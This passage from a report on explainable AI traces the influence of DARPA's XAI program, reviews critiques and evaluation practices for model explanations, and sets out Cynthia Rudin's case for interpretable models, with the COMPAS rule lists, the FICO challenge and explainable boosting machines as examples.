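The smallest total is probably the least informative about the field's size. Its search returned exactly 3,000 documents before cleaning, which suggests that the search stopped at a limit.

Jacovi's collection of papers is the most carefully documented. It required two keywords, which kept out most irrelevant papers, and 99 of a random sample of 100 were about explaining AI. But the rule also favored DARPA's label. An abstract that contains "explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)" passes because the phrase and the abbreviation are separate keywords, while one that mentions "interpretable machine learning" once, with no other keyword, does not. Jacovi partly corrected for this by adding papers from reading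 lists and from the references of papers already in the collection, and acknowledged a remaining bias toward papers that use the keywords.

### When did the growth happen?

Vilone and Longo (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence: a Systematic Review*, traced the literature back to MYCIN's time, finding scattered papers in the 1970s and 1980s, slightly more attention in the 1990s, and a recognized body of knowledge only after 2010. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, includes just five papers from 2014 and three from 2015, with growth after that. It suggests that the topic may have been less popular then, or the terms not yet in use. Keyword counts can't distinguish these possibilities because they miss papers that explain a model without using the expected terms.

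The best-known chart of the growth has the same problem. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI): Concepts, Taxonomies, Opportunities and Challenges*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) searched Scopus for publications from 2012 to December 10, 2019, and concluded that interest had not spread through the research community until 2017. They searched for "Interpretable Artificial Intelligence", "XAI" and "Explainable Artificial Intelligence", but not "interpretable machine learning", the name that competed with DARPA's. Their chart therefore can't show whether the XAI label attracted new work or was applied to work that would have appeared anyway.

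According to later publication counts, most of the growth came after the program's early years. Shrinivasa and colleagues found very few publications before 2018, a slow rise from 2019, and a steep rise after 2020, with a peak in 2023 and 2024. They also cite Celepkolu and colleagues' finding that output grew by about 62 percent by 2024. Outside computer science, Jacovi found the biggest jumps in 2016, 2018 and 2021, with especially fast growth in medicine.

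AI research as a whole was also large and growing. The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* counted about 242,740 AI publications in computer science in 2023. The largest XAI total, which covers many years, equals about 7.5 percent of that one year's output. The share of AI papers that deal with explanation would measure the movement's growth better than raw counts, but none of these studies reports it.

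### Press coverage and workshops

In its November 2017 update, DARPA showed a slide titled "XAI In the News" with 14 articles published between April and November of that year. Five of the headlines name DARPA, including "Inside DARPA's Push to Make Artificial Intelligence Explain Itself". Two announce that teams had joined the program. Others have no obvious connection to the program, such as one about Oracle's research on explainable AI and another about an argument between Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

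Two of the articles appeared before the program's kickoff meeting on May 9 to 11, 2017. Will Knight's "The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI" was published on April 11, and the Oracle story on May 5. Journalists were therefore interested in the problem before the teams started work, although DARPA had announced its plans the previous August. The slide is weak evidence about press coverage in general, because the articles were chosen by people with a program to promote. Still, the headlines suggest how the idea reached the public. Three use the phrase "explain itself", which is easier to grasp than "interpretability", and none use the latter.

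Workshops spread the subject among researchers. Gunning and Aha listed recent XAI-related workshops at conferences on machine learning (ICML and NeurIPS), general AI (IJCAI), and human-computer interaction (CHI and IUI). These fields match the mix of skills that DARPA had asked its teams to combine. But DARPA did not start the practice of holding such workshops, since Goodman and Flaxman had already presented their paper on the GDPR at a machine-learning workshop on interpretability in 2016.

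### The surveys that fixed the vocabulary

*Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (2018) was one of the first large surveys with XAI in its title. It introduced newcomers to what Adadi and Berrada called a "young and rapidly growing body of research". Schwalbe and Finzel rely on this survey for their account of how DARPA popularized the term. They link the term's spread to a DARPA paper and cite Gunning and Aha's article, but that article came out in 2019, after the survey. Adadi and Berrada must have had an earlier DARPA document in mind, most likely the 2016 announcement.

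Barredo Arrieta and colleagues covered about 400 contributions and did more to settle the terminology. They started from Gunning's statement of the program's goal but thought it left out other purposes, such as finding causes and checking fairness. They proposed instead that an AI system is explainable to a particular audience if the details or reasons it gives make its workings clear to that audience.

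They also distinguished interpretability, a passive property meaning how much sense a model makes to a person, from explainability, an active one covering anything a model does to clarify its own workings. This roughly matches the distinction between interpretable models and post-hoc explanations. They classified transparent models by whether a person can work through the whole model, understand each of its parts, or understand the procedure that produces its output. A very large decision tree may meet only the last criterion.

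They proposed a very broad definition, which counts any means of reducing a model's complexity or simplifying its outputs as an XAI approach. By that definition, LIME, the early heat maps and Rudin's rule lists are all XAI, although their inventors developed them before the program began and often under other names. Jacovi's definition of the field likewise includes articles that were not presented as explanation research, as long as other people treat them that way. The program's name became the field's name mostly because survey writers needed a heading for a scattered literature and applied the one DARPA had made familiar, including to work from before 2016.

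The surveys then became among the field's most cited documents. In Shrinivasa and colleagues' ranking, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues come first with 8,402 citations, and Adadi and Berrada are third with 5,507, ahead of LIME with 4,905. The order is doubtful, because Knab and colleagues had found more than four times as many papers citing LIME, and OpenAlex may have split LIME's citations among versions of the paper. It still seems clear that many researchers learned the subject through these surveys.

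Surveys of explainable AI soon became so numerous that researchers began reviewing the surveys themselves. Vilone and Longo reviewed 53 in 2020, and *Explainable AI (XAI): A Systematic Meta-Survey* (2021) selected 58 from a search up to February 2021. Schwalbe and Finzel's survey of surveys also appeared in 2021.

### Public money in Europe

The clearest case of a funding program that took up the explainable AI label is NL4XAI (Interactive Natural Language Technology for Explainable Artificial Intelligence). It was a Marie Curie doctoral network, in which the European Union pays a group of institutions to train doctoral researchers together. In *The NL4XAI program*, Alonso-Moral traces the idea to 2016, when he was a visiting researcher at the University of Aberdeen. After DARPA's call for proposals came out and he attended a talk on Marie Curie networks, he began to plan a training program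 that combined XAI with natural language generation, the automatic writing of text. The EU approved the grant in 2019.

The network ran until 2024 and linked 20 institutions. It recruited 16 researchers for 11 doctoral projects because some of the first recruits resigned and were replaced. They produced 58 publications, including 36 conference papers and seven dissertations. Some of this work, such as a measure for identifying reliable surrogate models, closely fits DARPA's original problem. Other work is further from it, including a dissertation on how people form opinions when they search the web on debated topics and another on putting logical formulas into ordinary language. By then XAI could cover much that was unrelated to explaining a black-box model.

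National governments also paid for related research, in these cases through individual grants rather than programs comparable to DARPA's. Germany's research ministry partly funded Schwalbe and Finzel's survey through Transparent Medical Expert Companion, a project that ran from 2018 to 2021. The economics ministry contributed through KI Wissen, a project on AI for cars. Spain's science ministry supports Alonso-Moral through a grant called MAIXAI4TRUST, which has a 2024 reference number.

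None of these acknowledgments includes a sum, so the funding can't be compared directly with DARPA's budget of roughly $73 million, though a network of 11 doctoral projects must have cost far less. Alonso-Moral's account is good evidence that DARPA's call influenced at least one European program, but the German grants could easily have existed without it.

### A conference under the same name

The World Conference on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI) began in 2023, two years after DARPA's program ended. Its third meeting, in Istanbul, received 224 submissions for its main track and accepted 96, according to the preface to the proceedings, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Guidotti, Schmid and Longo, 2025). With papers from the other tracks, the proceedings fill five volumes. More than 300 people reviewed the papers.

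In the preface, the editors attribute the demand for XAI to the growing number of uses for AI and the requirements of the EU AI Act, and do not mention DARPA. The term was still in use after DARPA's program ended, now with a new justification, with help from researchers who had written the surveys. Luca Longo, who had co-written the 2020 review, was general chair, and Schwalbe and Finzel served on the program committee.

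The conference suggests that the community is stable but fairly small. Its 96 papers are a tiny part of what researchers publish under the label each year, and most of the rest presumably go to general AI conferences and to journals in fields such as medicine. The goals of 2016 are also still in use. At a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German center for computer science meetings, Simone Stumpf of the University of Glasgow used them to judge current studies. Her summary of the talk, in *Explainability in Focus*, includes the requirement that explanations be useful to people without AI knowledge and lead to appropriate trust.

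### How much of this did DARPA cause?

DARPA probably deserves most of the credit for popularizing the name XAI. The abbreviation had existed since the 2004 paper on the Army training game but hadn't caught on, and it spread within about a year of DARPA's announcement. The most cited survey took DARPA's wording as its starting point. The name was also public for nine months before the program's teams started work.

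The case that DARPA caused the research is much weaker. LIME and the GDPR both came before the teams started work. Jacovi lists the ten computer science papers that XAI researchers in that field cite most, including LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients. Five came out before 2017, and the other five first appeared during 2017, when the teams had barely begun. None came from the program's later work, which is striking even though older papers have had more time to collect citations. DARPA sometimes hired people who had already made their contribution. For example, Devi Parikh and Dhruv Batra, two of Grad-CAM's inventors, were on the Raytheon BBN team, which listed Grad-CAM in its 2017 plan.

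Vilone and Longo attribute the growth mainly to the popularity of machine learning, especially deep learning. That explanation fits the timing better than DARPA's funding does, since publications rose most steeply as the program was ending. It also fits the 2016 jump outside computer science, because most papers published that year must have been under way before DARPA's August announcement. But that jump may be partly noise, and Jacovi treats 2016 as a possible outlier in a related chart.

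The GDPR's influence is harder to assess. In Jacovi's collection, 44 percent of the citations that computer scientists made to law papers went to a single article, "Accountable Algorithms", which suggests that few of them read much law. But the database files Goodman and Flaxman's paper on the GDPR under mathematics, so the count of law citations misses some of the regulation's influence.

Researchers could separate DARPA's effect on the name from its effect on the research by identifying papers by their content and then recording which label each one used. Suppose researchers published 100 papers on explaining models in 2015 and 200 in 2016, and the number was doubling every year. If DARPA supplied only a name, there should be about 400 in 2017, with a sudden rise in the share labeled explainable AI. If DARPA also caused new research, the total should be well above 400. Jacovi's public collection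 of titles, abstracts and dates would allow a first attempt, although it favors papers that use the label, which would exaggerate DARPA's effect.

Funding acknowledgments would show how many of the papers DARPA paid for. Research on algorithmic fairness would also be a useful comparison, because it too benefited from the GDPR and from press coverage such as ProPublica's, but had no DARPA program to give it a name. If fairness research grew just as fast over the same years, it would be hard to argue that DARPA's program was the main reason explanation research grew.

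## What counts as a good explanation, and did researchers test for it?

Researchers promised explainable or interpretable AI in thousands of papers, but they did not agree on what those words required. Between 2016 and 2020, several criticized the field's basic concepts, and others later counted how often anyone had tested an explanation on people.

### One word for several aims

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observed that papers often declared a model interpretable without defining the term. He found five different aims behind it:

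- **Trust:** people want confidence that the model will do well in real use.
- **Causality:** scientists hope the model will give them clues about causes in the world.
- **Transferability:** the model should keep working when conditions change.
- **Informativeness:** a person making a decision wants more from the model than a bare answer.
- **Fairness:** people want to check that decisions are ethical.

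An explanation that serves one aim can fail another. Lipton gives the example of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. Those patients did die less often, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. An accurate explanation of the model would help an engineer see the danger of using it to decide who needs urgent care, but it might lead a scientist looking for causes to conclude, wrongly, that asthma protects people.

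He thought that, whatever their aim, people ask for interpretability when accuracy on test data does not capture everything they care about.

The properties that supposedly make a model interpretable varied just as much. Lipton sorted them into three kinds, one of which was whether a person can work through the whole model. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues later used much the same three in their survey. Simple models don't always have these properties. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity, so a weight that looks easy to read may mislead.

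Lipton pointed out that humans have none of these properties either. People give reasons after the fact, and admissions officers have used words like "leadership" to disguise discrimination. He warned that developers who tune explanations to satisfy people could end up producing "misleading but plausible explanations".

### When people need an explanation, and three ways to test one

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim thought that most evaluation came down to "you'll know it when you see it". They first asked when people need an explanation. Software that sorts mail by postal code doesn't need one, either because its mistakes do little harm or because long use has shown that it works.

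Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need explanations when a problem is incomplete, meaning that nobody can write down everything the system should do. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty, which can be measured. Engineers can calculate how far off an estimate of a missile's position might be. But a medical system that aims only to lower cholesterol is incomplete if its designers forgot to consider whether patients will keep taking the treatment. An explanation can help a doctor notice the omission, but it may not be enough. Most of the data scientists whom Kaur and colleagues studied failed to notice planted errors they were looking at.

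Doshi-Velez and Kim then proposed three levels of evaluation.

| Level | Who takes part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts doing the real task | Doctors diagnose patients with and without the explanations |
| Human-grounded | Lay people doing a simplified task | People see an input and an explanation, then predict the model's output |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A program checks how few features or branches a model uses |

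*A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (2018) gives real examples of the first two kinds of evaluation. One group worked closely with a hospital's medical team and managers on a tool for finding errors in models, to shorten processing times in the emergency department. Another group tested decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules that can each be read on their own. People understood these more accurately and quickly than ordered lists of rules.

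The third level, which includes the deletion test for heat maps, requires the fewest resources. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought it most appropriate once someone had shown, with human subjects, that what it measures matters. Otherwise a researcher can make a model ever sparser without knowing whether anyone finds it easier to understand. They also set a demanding standard for the first level, where they wanted researchers to compare a system's explanations with ones written by people.

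### Explanations built for their builders

Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, blamed the weak explanations on the people designing them. In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) borrowed the phrase "the inmates running the asylum" from Alan Cooper, who had used it to argue that software is often hard to use because programmers design it for themselves. They thought AI researchers were making the same mistake, since the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what would help someone who doesn't.

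As evidence, the critics checked the 23 articles on the reading list for a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. Seventeen were on topic, and 11 of those cited no research on how people explain things to each other. Three of the 17 were surveys or position papers with no method to test. Of the other 14, four reported tests with people, including the LIME paper and the 2004 paper on the Army training game. The sample is small, but the workshop's own community had compiled the list, so the critics had not picked papers to suit their argument.

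Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017, published in a journal in 2019) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. His most influential point was that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. If someone asks why Mr. Jones opened the window, and means why he didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, "because he was hot" is a poor answer because being hot explains both.

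A loan applicant who asks a bank "Why did you refuse me?" may mean "when you lent to me last year" or "when you lent to my neighbor". A missed payment in the spring might explain the change since last year, while the size of the applicant's debts might explain the difference from the neighbor. SHAP compares the applicant with an average, so it doesn't explain either difference.

A contrast also makes explaining easier. Miller imagined a program that labels pictures of insects and spiders. To explain why it chose "spider" over "beetle", it can mention that the animal has eight legs rather than six and leave out everything the two have in common.

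He also concluded that people expect one or two selected causes rather than a complete list, that they find causes more satisfying than probabilities, and that explanation is a social exchange and depends on what the listener already knows. A chart that shows every reader the same 20 scores fits these conclusions poorly.

*Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) credits Miller's point about contrast with inspiring much of the work on counterfactual explanations, although Wachter and colleagues had arrived at them separately through the law. In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (2024), Räz disagrees that every explanation is contrastive. He also thinks researchers should consider contrasts between models and between datasets, not only between inputs. For example, an applicant might reasonably ask why the bank's new model refuses people whom the old one accepted.

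Miller and colleagues reported research showing that people care more about whether an explanation is useful and relevant than about whether the stated cause is likely to be true, and that they prefer simple explanations even to more probable ones. A system designed around those preferences could therefore give explanations that are simple and appealing but wrong.

### Faithful without being plausible, and the reverse

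In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a 2020 paper on language-processing systems, Jacovi and Goldberg argued that researchers often confused faithfulness with plausibility. An explanation can have one without the other. The bad classifier in the LIME experiment called a husky a wolf because there was snow in the picture, an explanation that is faithful but sounds absurd. DARPA's sample explanation for the woodpecker, which mentioned the red spot on its crown, was plausible but may not have been faithful.

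They thought the second combination could be more dangerous. Suppose a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will commit another crime, along with a convincing explanation that cites past convictions. If the model really relied on the defendant's neighborhood, the judge may give the prediction more weight than it deserves.

Testing whether explanations help people doesn't establish whether they describe the model's reasoning accurately. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a heat map that highlights random meaningful words in a text whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Suppose the model sorts 100 reviews into positive and negative and gets 80 right. A user who accepts its answer when words are highlighted and reverses it when punctuation is highlighted will get all 100 right, even though the heat map misrepresents the model's reasoning every time.

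No real system could do this so neatly, because it would have to know when the model was wrong. But if explanations tend to look even slightly better when the model is right, they will help users a little, whether or not they are faithful. Better decisions, one of DARPA's five measures, are therefore good evidence that an explanation is useful but poor evidence that it is faithful. Asking people to judge faithfulness directly doesn't work either, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

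Jacovi and Goldberg also criticized the technical tests. Researchers typically looked for a case in which a method gave a wrong account of a model, then declared the method unfaithful. An explanation simpler than the model has to leave something out, so a determined critic will nearly always find such a case. Jacovi and Goldberg proposed grading faithfulness instead. A method might be faithful enough for movie reviews but not for answering questions, or for some kinds of input but not others. They left it to others to develop the measure. Grading faithfulness seems the right goal, although a bank would also have to know whether its method is reliable for a particular refusal.

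### Is interpretability what people need?

The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubted that the black-box problem was as important as nearly everyone assumed. In *Against Interpretability* (2020) she argued that "interpretability" has no precise meaning for algorithms, so nobody can check whether a technical property amounts to it. She also argued that people usually want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as justified decisions or freedom from discrimination, which may be achievable in other ways. A bank worried about discrimination could compare refusal rates between groups without examining how its network works internally.

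She also thought that describing a network's computation would often be the wrong kind of explanation. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, quotes her comparing this to someone who is asked for the reasons behind an answer and responds "with an account of how their neurons are firing". That account could be entirely accurate without showing that the answer was justified.

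Krishnan's critics mostly accepted part of this. Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher found her point about other solutions compelling, but argued in *What is Interpretability?* (2021) that it was no reason to stop trying to define the term, especially when so many writers were confusing it with others. Claus Beisbart and Tim Räz answered the charge of vagueness in *Philosophy of science at sea* (2022). They argued that computer scientists define interpretability through understanding and explanation, which philosophers have long studied and can help to clarify. Grote took a middle position on medicine in *The Allure of Simplicity*. He thinks opacity is a problem insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that a model works on new patients or that doctors make good decisions with it. Krishnan conceded that she had not made a decisive case for abandoning the concepts.

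Doshi-Velez and Kim's earlier argument is probably the best answer to her. A bank can test for discrimination if it knows which groups to compare. Testing helps much less with problems that nobody has thought of, such as the newsgroup classifier's reliance on message headers, which LIME exposed.

### How many papers tested explanations on people?

Suh and colleagues, at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, tried to count the papers that had tested their explanations on human subjects. They searched titles and abstracts in the Scopus database for "XAI", or for words like "explainable", "interpretable" and "transparent" next to "AI" or "machine learning". They found 18,254 papers after excluding reviews, workshop papers and papers not in English. They kept only those whose title or abstract had a word like "human" or "user" just before one like "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". That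 left 253 papers, and three people scored each one.

Sixteen of the 253 papers were off topic. Of the other 237, 128 included tests of their explanations on people and 109 did not. The 128 are 0.7 percent of the original 18,254 papers, which became the headline figure.

The 0.7 percent estimate is almost certainly too low. The team did not read the roughly 18,000 papers that the second search excluded, and the search terms did not include "user study", a very common name for this kind of experiment. The first search also caught papers that applied an existing method to medical data, for example, and had no new kind of explanation to test. Suh and colleagues anticipated the objection and argued that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7 percent. But they also cited smaller reviews that found much higher shares, including Wells and Bednarz's review of 25 papers on explainable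 reinforcement learning and *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*.

| Review | Papers considered | Share tested on people |
|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 14 from a workshop reading list | 29% |
| Wells and Bednarz | 25 on reinforcement learning | 32% |
| *From Anecdotal Evidence* | 300 from leading AI conferences | About 20% |
| Suh and colleagues, narrow group | 237 that mentioned human testing or feedback | 54% |
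| Suh and colleagues, all papers | 18,254 from Scopus | 0.7% |

Among papers that propose a new method, the true share that ran tests with people is probably closer to a fifth or a third than to 1 percent. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory that the team had expected 30 or 40 percent, which is about what the two smallest reviews found. Suh and colleagues wrote that Miller and colleagues had found no tests with people, but the table in Miller and colleagues' paper lists four among the on-topic papers.

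The quality of the 128 tests may be a bigger problem than their number. Thirteen of the papers did not report how many people took part, and some tested only two or three experts. Many asked participants whether an explanation was explainable, or compared it with an obviously bad one with grammatical errors or faulty logic. In 2019, Mueller and colleagues had urged researchers to report their participants, instructions, tasks and control conditions as experimental psychologists do.

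Asking people whether they like an explanation is a weak test of it. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people practice choosing the best age to claim Social Security, the US public pension. A third got useful explanations, a third got empty ones with no new information, and a third got none. On a later test, people given useful explanations made smaller errors than those given empty ones, but the two groups rated their explanations as equally satisfying.

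### What researchers agreed on in 2025

Twenty researchers met at Dagstuhl in spring 2025 to design experiments that others could reuse. Timo Speith of the University of Bayreuth told them that he had found, in 160 publications, nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explanations, many of which overlapped or appeared under different names. According to *Explainability in Focus*, the seminar's report, the participants agreed that evaluators should measure both how well users understand a system and how well they think they do. They also agreed that evaluators should separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which they can observe, and should check an explanation's fidelity, the group's preferred word for faithfulness, before testing it on people.

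The right measures of an explanation depend on its purpose. For an auditor, fidelity to the model and real understanding matter most, and how well the person and the AI perform as a team is irrelevant. For a nurse deciding which of ten patients gets the only free intensive-care bed, team performance is central.

The group sketched an experiment in which the nurse chooses a patient, sees the AI's ranking and can then change her choice. Some nurses would see only the ranking, and others would also see a counterfactual or a feature attribution that explains why one patient ranks above another. The AI would be right 80 percent of the time, and the evaluators would report results separately for its correct and incorrect rankings. That would let them measure both overreliance and the opposite problem of ignoring correct rankings. This is only a plan, but it combines Miller's contrasts with Doshi-Velez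 and Kim's most demanding level of evaluation.

For a different experiment, the participants could not settle whether to tell people the AI's real accuracy or a fixed figure such as 95 percent, although the AI was designed to make three mistakes in 20 cases. An inflated figure would make it hard to measure appropriate trust, since people would rely on the AI too much partly because the researchers had overstated its accuracy.

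Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI disagreed more fundamentally with the emphasis on fidelity. He defined an explanation as a well-founded argument for why a conclusion is valid, which need not reflect what the model did to reach it. In his group's work, a language model writes out such an argument and then checks whether it accepts each fact and step. If the conclusion is wrong, a user can find the faulty step and may be able to correct it. An argument like this could help someone refused a loan see whether the decision was defensible, but it could not rule out that the bank's model had relied on the applicant's race.

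## Is it better to use a model that needs no separate explanation?

If the bank's model were a short list of rules, anyone at the bank could read the list and see whether it mentioned race. Cynthia Rudin, the Duke University computer scientist whose rule lists DARPA had cited, thinks that high-stakes decisions should nearly always use models like this. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued roughly as follows:

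1. A post-hoc explanation can't match the model everywhere. If it did, the bank could discard the model and use the explanation.
2. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. In decisions about parole, loans or medical treatment, such errors can do serious harm.
3. When the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age or income, an interpretable model is usually about as accurate as a black box.
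4. The black box therefore adds risk for no benefit, and people should use the interpretable model.

### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin imagines an explanation that agrees with the model's predictions 90 percent of the time, and so is wrong 10 percent of the time. Those errors are easier to find, because anyone who can run both can compare the results. It is harder to catch an explanation that matches the model's predictions but gives the wrong reason for them. Suppose a model predicts new arrests from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. A surrogate model could imitate it well with a rule based on race. The explanation given to a defendant would then cite race, although the original model never used it.

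The claim that explanations must be wrong fits surrogate models best. A counterfactual explanation can be exactly true of the model, and so can a Shapley value calculated without approximation, but both leave things out. Rudin objects that a bank can't know which counterfactual would be easiest for a particular applicant to act on. She also shows two nearly identical heat maps for one photograph of a husky, one with the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other with the evidence for "transverse flute". She suggests calling such things summaries of predictions instead of explanations.

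The first step of Rudin's argument is too strong as she states it, but she needs only a weaker claim, that the explanation omits something and its reader can't tell what. Her argument depends more on the interpretable model being as accurate as the black box. If the black box made noticeably fewer diagnostic mistakes, a hospital might reasonably accept some bad explanations.

### COMPAS and a list of three rules

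Rudin's main example was COMPAS, which uses a secret formula to score how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. For *Machine Bias*, published in May 2016, ProPublica reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked how many faced new charges within two years. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) reported that the score predicted reoffending correctly 61 percent of the time, but violent reoffending only 20 percent of the time. ProPublica also concluded that COMPAS was biased, partly because it more often wrongly rated Black defendants than white defendants as likely to reoffend.

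Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a paper that Rudin co-wrote, used the same data to look for a readable model that did as well. Their algorithm, CORELS, produced this list:

| Check in this order | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Male and aged 18 to 20 | New charge within two years |
| Aged 21 or 22, with two or three prior offenses | New charge within two years |
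| More than three prior offenses | New charge within two years |
| Anyone else | No new charge |

Seven of ten test runs gave essentially this list, and the other three added a rule for people aged 23 to 25. The version that Rudin reprinted has 21 to 23 in the second rule. On people left out of training, the lists were right 66.5 percent of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0 percent. The results varied by almost two points from run to run, so the two were effectively tied. Predicting "no new charge" for everyone would have been right about 54 percent of the time.

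CORELS looks for the list $f$ with the smallest value of

$$\frac{\text{training cases that } f \text{ gets wrong}}{\text{all training cases}} + \lambda \times (\text{number of rules in } f)$$

With $\lambda = 0.005$, adding a rule is worthwhile only if it corrects at least 0.5 percent of the training cases, or about 31 people out of 6,217. The algorithm had about 122 conditions to choose from, which can form about 1.8 million ordered lists of three rules. To avoid checking them all, it calculates the lowest total that any extension of a partial list could reach, and drops the partial list if that total is worse than that of the best complete list so far. Once no lists remain to check, the best one found is provably optimal for the training data.

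This is strong evidence that keeping COMPAS secret did not make it more accurate, at least in Broward County. It is weaker evidence about complicated models, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if its owner published it. However, Angelino and colleagues report that their rule lists matched random forests in accuracy.

The short list also has practical advantages. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, so if typists got 1 percent of them wrong, most defendants would have at least one error in their file. A judge can also see what the list leaves out, such as the seriousness of the current charge, and can object that it flags a 19-year-old man with no record but not a 40-year-old with three prior offenses.

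None of this makes the list fair. When CORELS was allowed to use race, none of its optimal lists did, but their errors were still distributed about as unevenly between Black and white defendants as COMPAS's were. Angelino and colleagues suggest this is because the Black defendants in the data were younger and had longer records, averaging 4.4 crimes compared with 2.6 for white defendants. They concede that their models may be unfair, but argue that people can debate a model's fairness more easily when they can read it.

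### The FICO challenge

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked researchers to build a black-box model to predict loan defaults and then explain it. The data were the home-credit applications that IBM later used in its toolkit's tutorial. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model instead, because all 23 features were already meaningful to people and most methods perform about equally well on such data (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*).

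Their model groups the features into ten small scores, such as one for late payments and another for the length of the credit history. Each score $r_k$ is a probability of default based only on its own group, and a final step combines the ten:

$$r_k = \sigma\Bigl(b_k + \sum_{p \in \text{group } k} f_p(x_p)\Bigr), \qquad r = \sigma\Bigl(b + \sum_k \alpha_k r_k\Bigr)$$

Here $x_p$ is the applicant's value for feature $p$, $f_p$ converts it into points, and $\sigma$ turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. The constants $b_k$ and $b$ and the weights $\alpha_k$ come from training. For example, an overall risk rating below 64 adds 1.799 points, a rating from 64 to 70 adds 1.017, and a rating of 81 or more subtracts 1.094. The team required that the points never increase as the rating improves, so a better rating can never raise the estimated risk, which an ordinary neural network doesn't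 guarantee.

*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021), a later version, compared the model with many others. "Steps" means the team had first cut each feature into ranges, as in the risk rating above.

| Model | Accuracy with steps | Accuracy with the original numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Rudin's team's model | 73.8% | (uses steps only) |
| XGBoost (gradient boosting) | 73.2% | 70.9% |
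| Best neural network with steps | 73.1% | 68.4% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 69.9% |

The differences in the middle column are smaller than the roughly two-point variation between test sets. Preparing the data carefully made more difference than the choice of model. Extreme simplicity still lowered accuracy somewhat, and a rule-based method from IBM researchers was right 71.1 percent of the time.

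FICO named winners from IBM, Duke and New York University, and concluded that they had shown complex algorithms could be explainable. That conclusion fit Duke's entry poorly, because the entry was meant to show that the task didn't need a complex algorithm. Chen and colleagues wondered whether they had served FICO's customers more than FICO itself, which might prefer to keep its formula secret.

### How an explainable boosting machine works

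The explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Nori and colleagues introduced in Microsoft's toolkit, takes a similar approach but needs less hand-building. It adds up one curve per feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features:

$$g(\text{risk}) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

$\beta_0$ is a starting value, $f_j$ is the curve for feature $j$, $f_{ij}$ is the extra effect of features $i$ and $j$ together, and $g$ converts a probability to a scale on which effects can be added. *Explainable artificial intelligence toward usable and trustworthy computer-aided early diagnosis* (2023), a study of multiple sclerosis, describes how the model is trained. The algorithm takes one feature, say debt, fits a very small decision tree that uses only debt, and adds a small fraction of the result to the debt curve. It then does the same for income and every other feature, and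 repeats the cycle many times. Because each change is tiny, the order of the features hardly matters. The small trees for debt add up to a single curve that the bank can print.

An invented applicant shows how the bank would read the result:

| Term | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −1.0 |
| Debts of $50,000 | +0.9 |
| Income of $40,000 | −0.3 |
| A missed payment last year | +0.6 |
| Home ownership | −0.2 |
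| Home ownership together with large debts | +0.4 |
| Total | +0.4 |

A total of 0.4 corresponds to a 60 percent chance of default. Without the missed payment the total would be −0.2, or 45 percent. These contributions are the model's actual calculation, so the bank doesn't need LIME or SHAP to estimate them. The table also shows that owning a home helps most people but hurts this applicant, which a single SHAP score for home ownership could hide.

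### What measurements show about DARPA's chart

Rudin called the smooth trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in DARPA's notional chart a myth, and doubted that it was fair to compare a 1984 decision-tree algorithm with a 2018 deep network.

Recent comparisons on tabular data mostly support her. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) tested six methods on 40 datasets. It scored them by AUC, which for the bank would be the chance that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random person who repaid. EBMs averaged 0.9188, compared with 0.9174 and 0.9168 for the gradient boosting programs LightGBM and XGBoost. The EBMs' small lead came from the 16 synthetic datasets. On the 24 real ones, the three were within about 0.001 of each other, with LightGBM slightly ahead. More compact interpretable models were 0.6 to 1.4 points behind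 the leaders.

The simplest models can do much worse than more complex ones. *XNNTab* (2025) compared methods on seven datasets, using a score from 0 to 1 that weights every class equally. Logistic regression nearly matched XGBoost on one dataset (0.701 against 0.716) but scored far lower on another (0.358 against 0.974). A single decision tree scored 0.932 on that second dataset, but only 0.448 on a third, where XGBoost scored 0.638.

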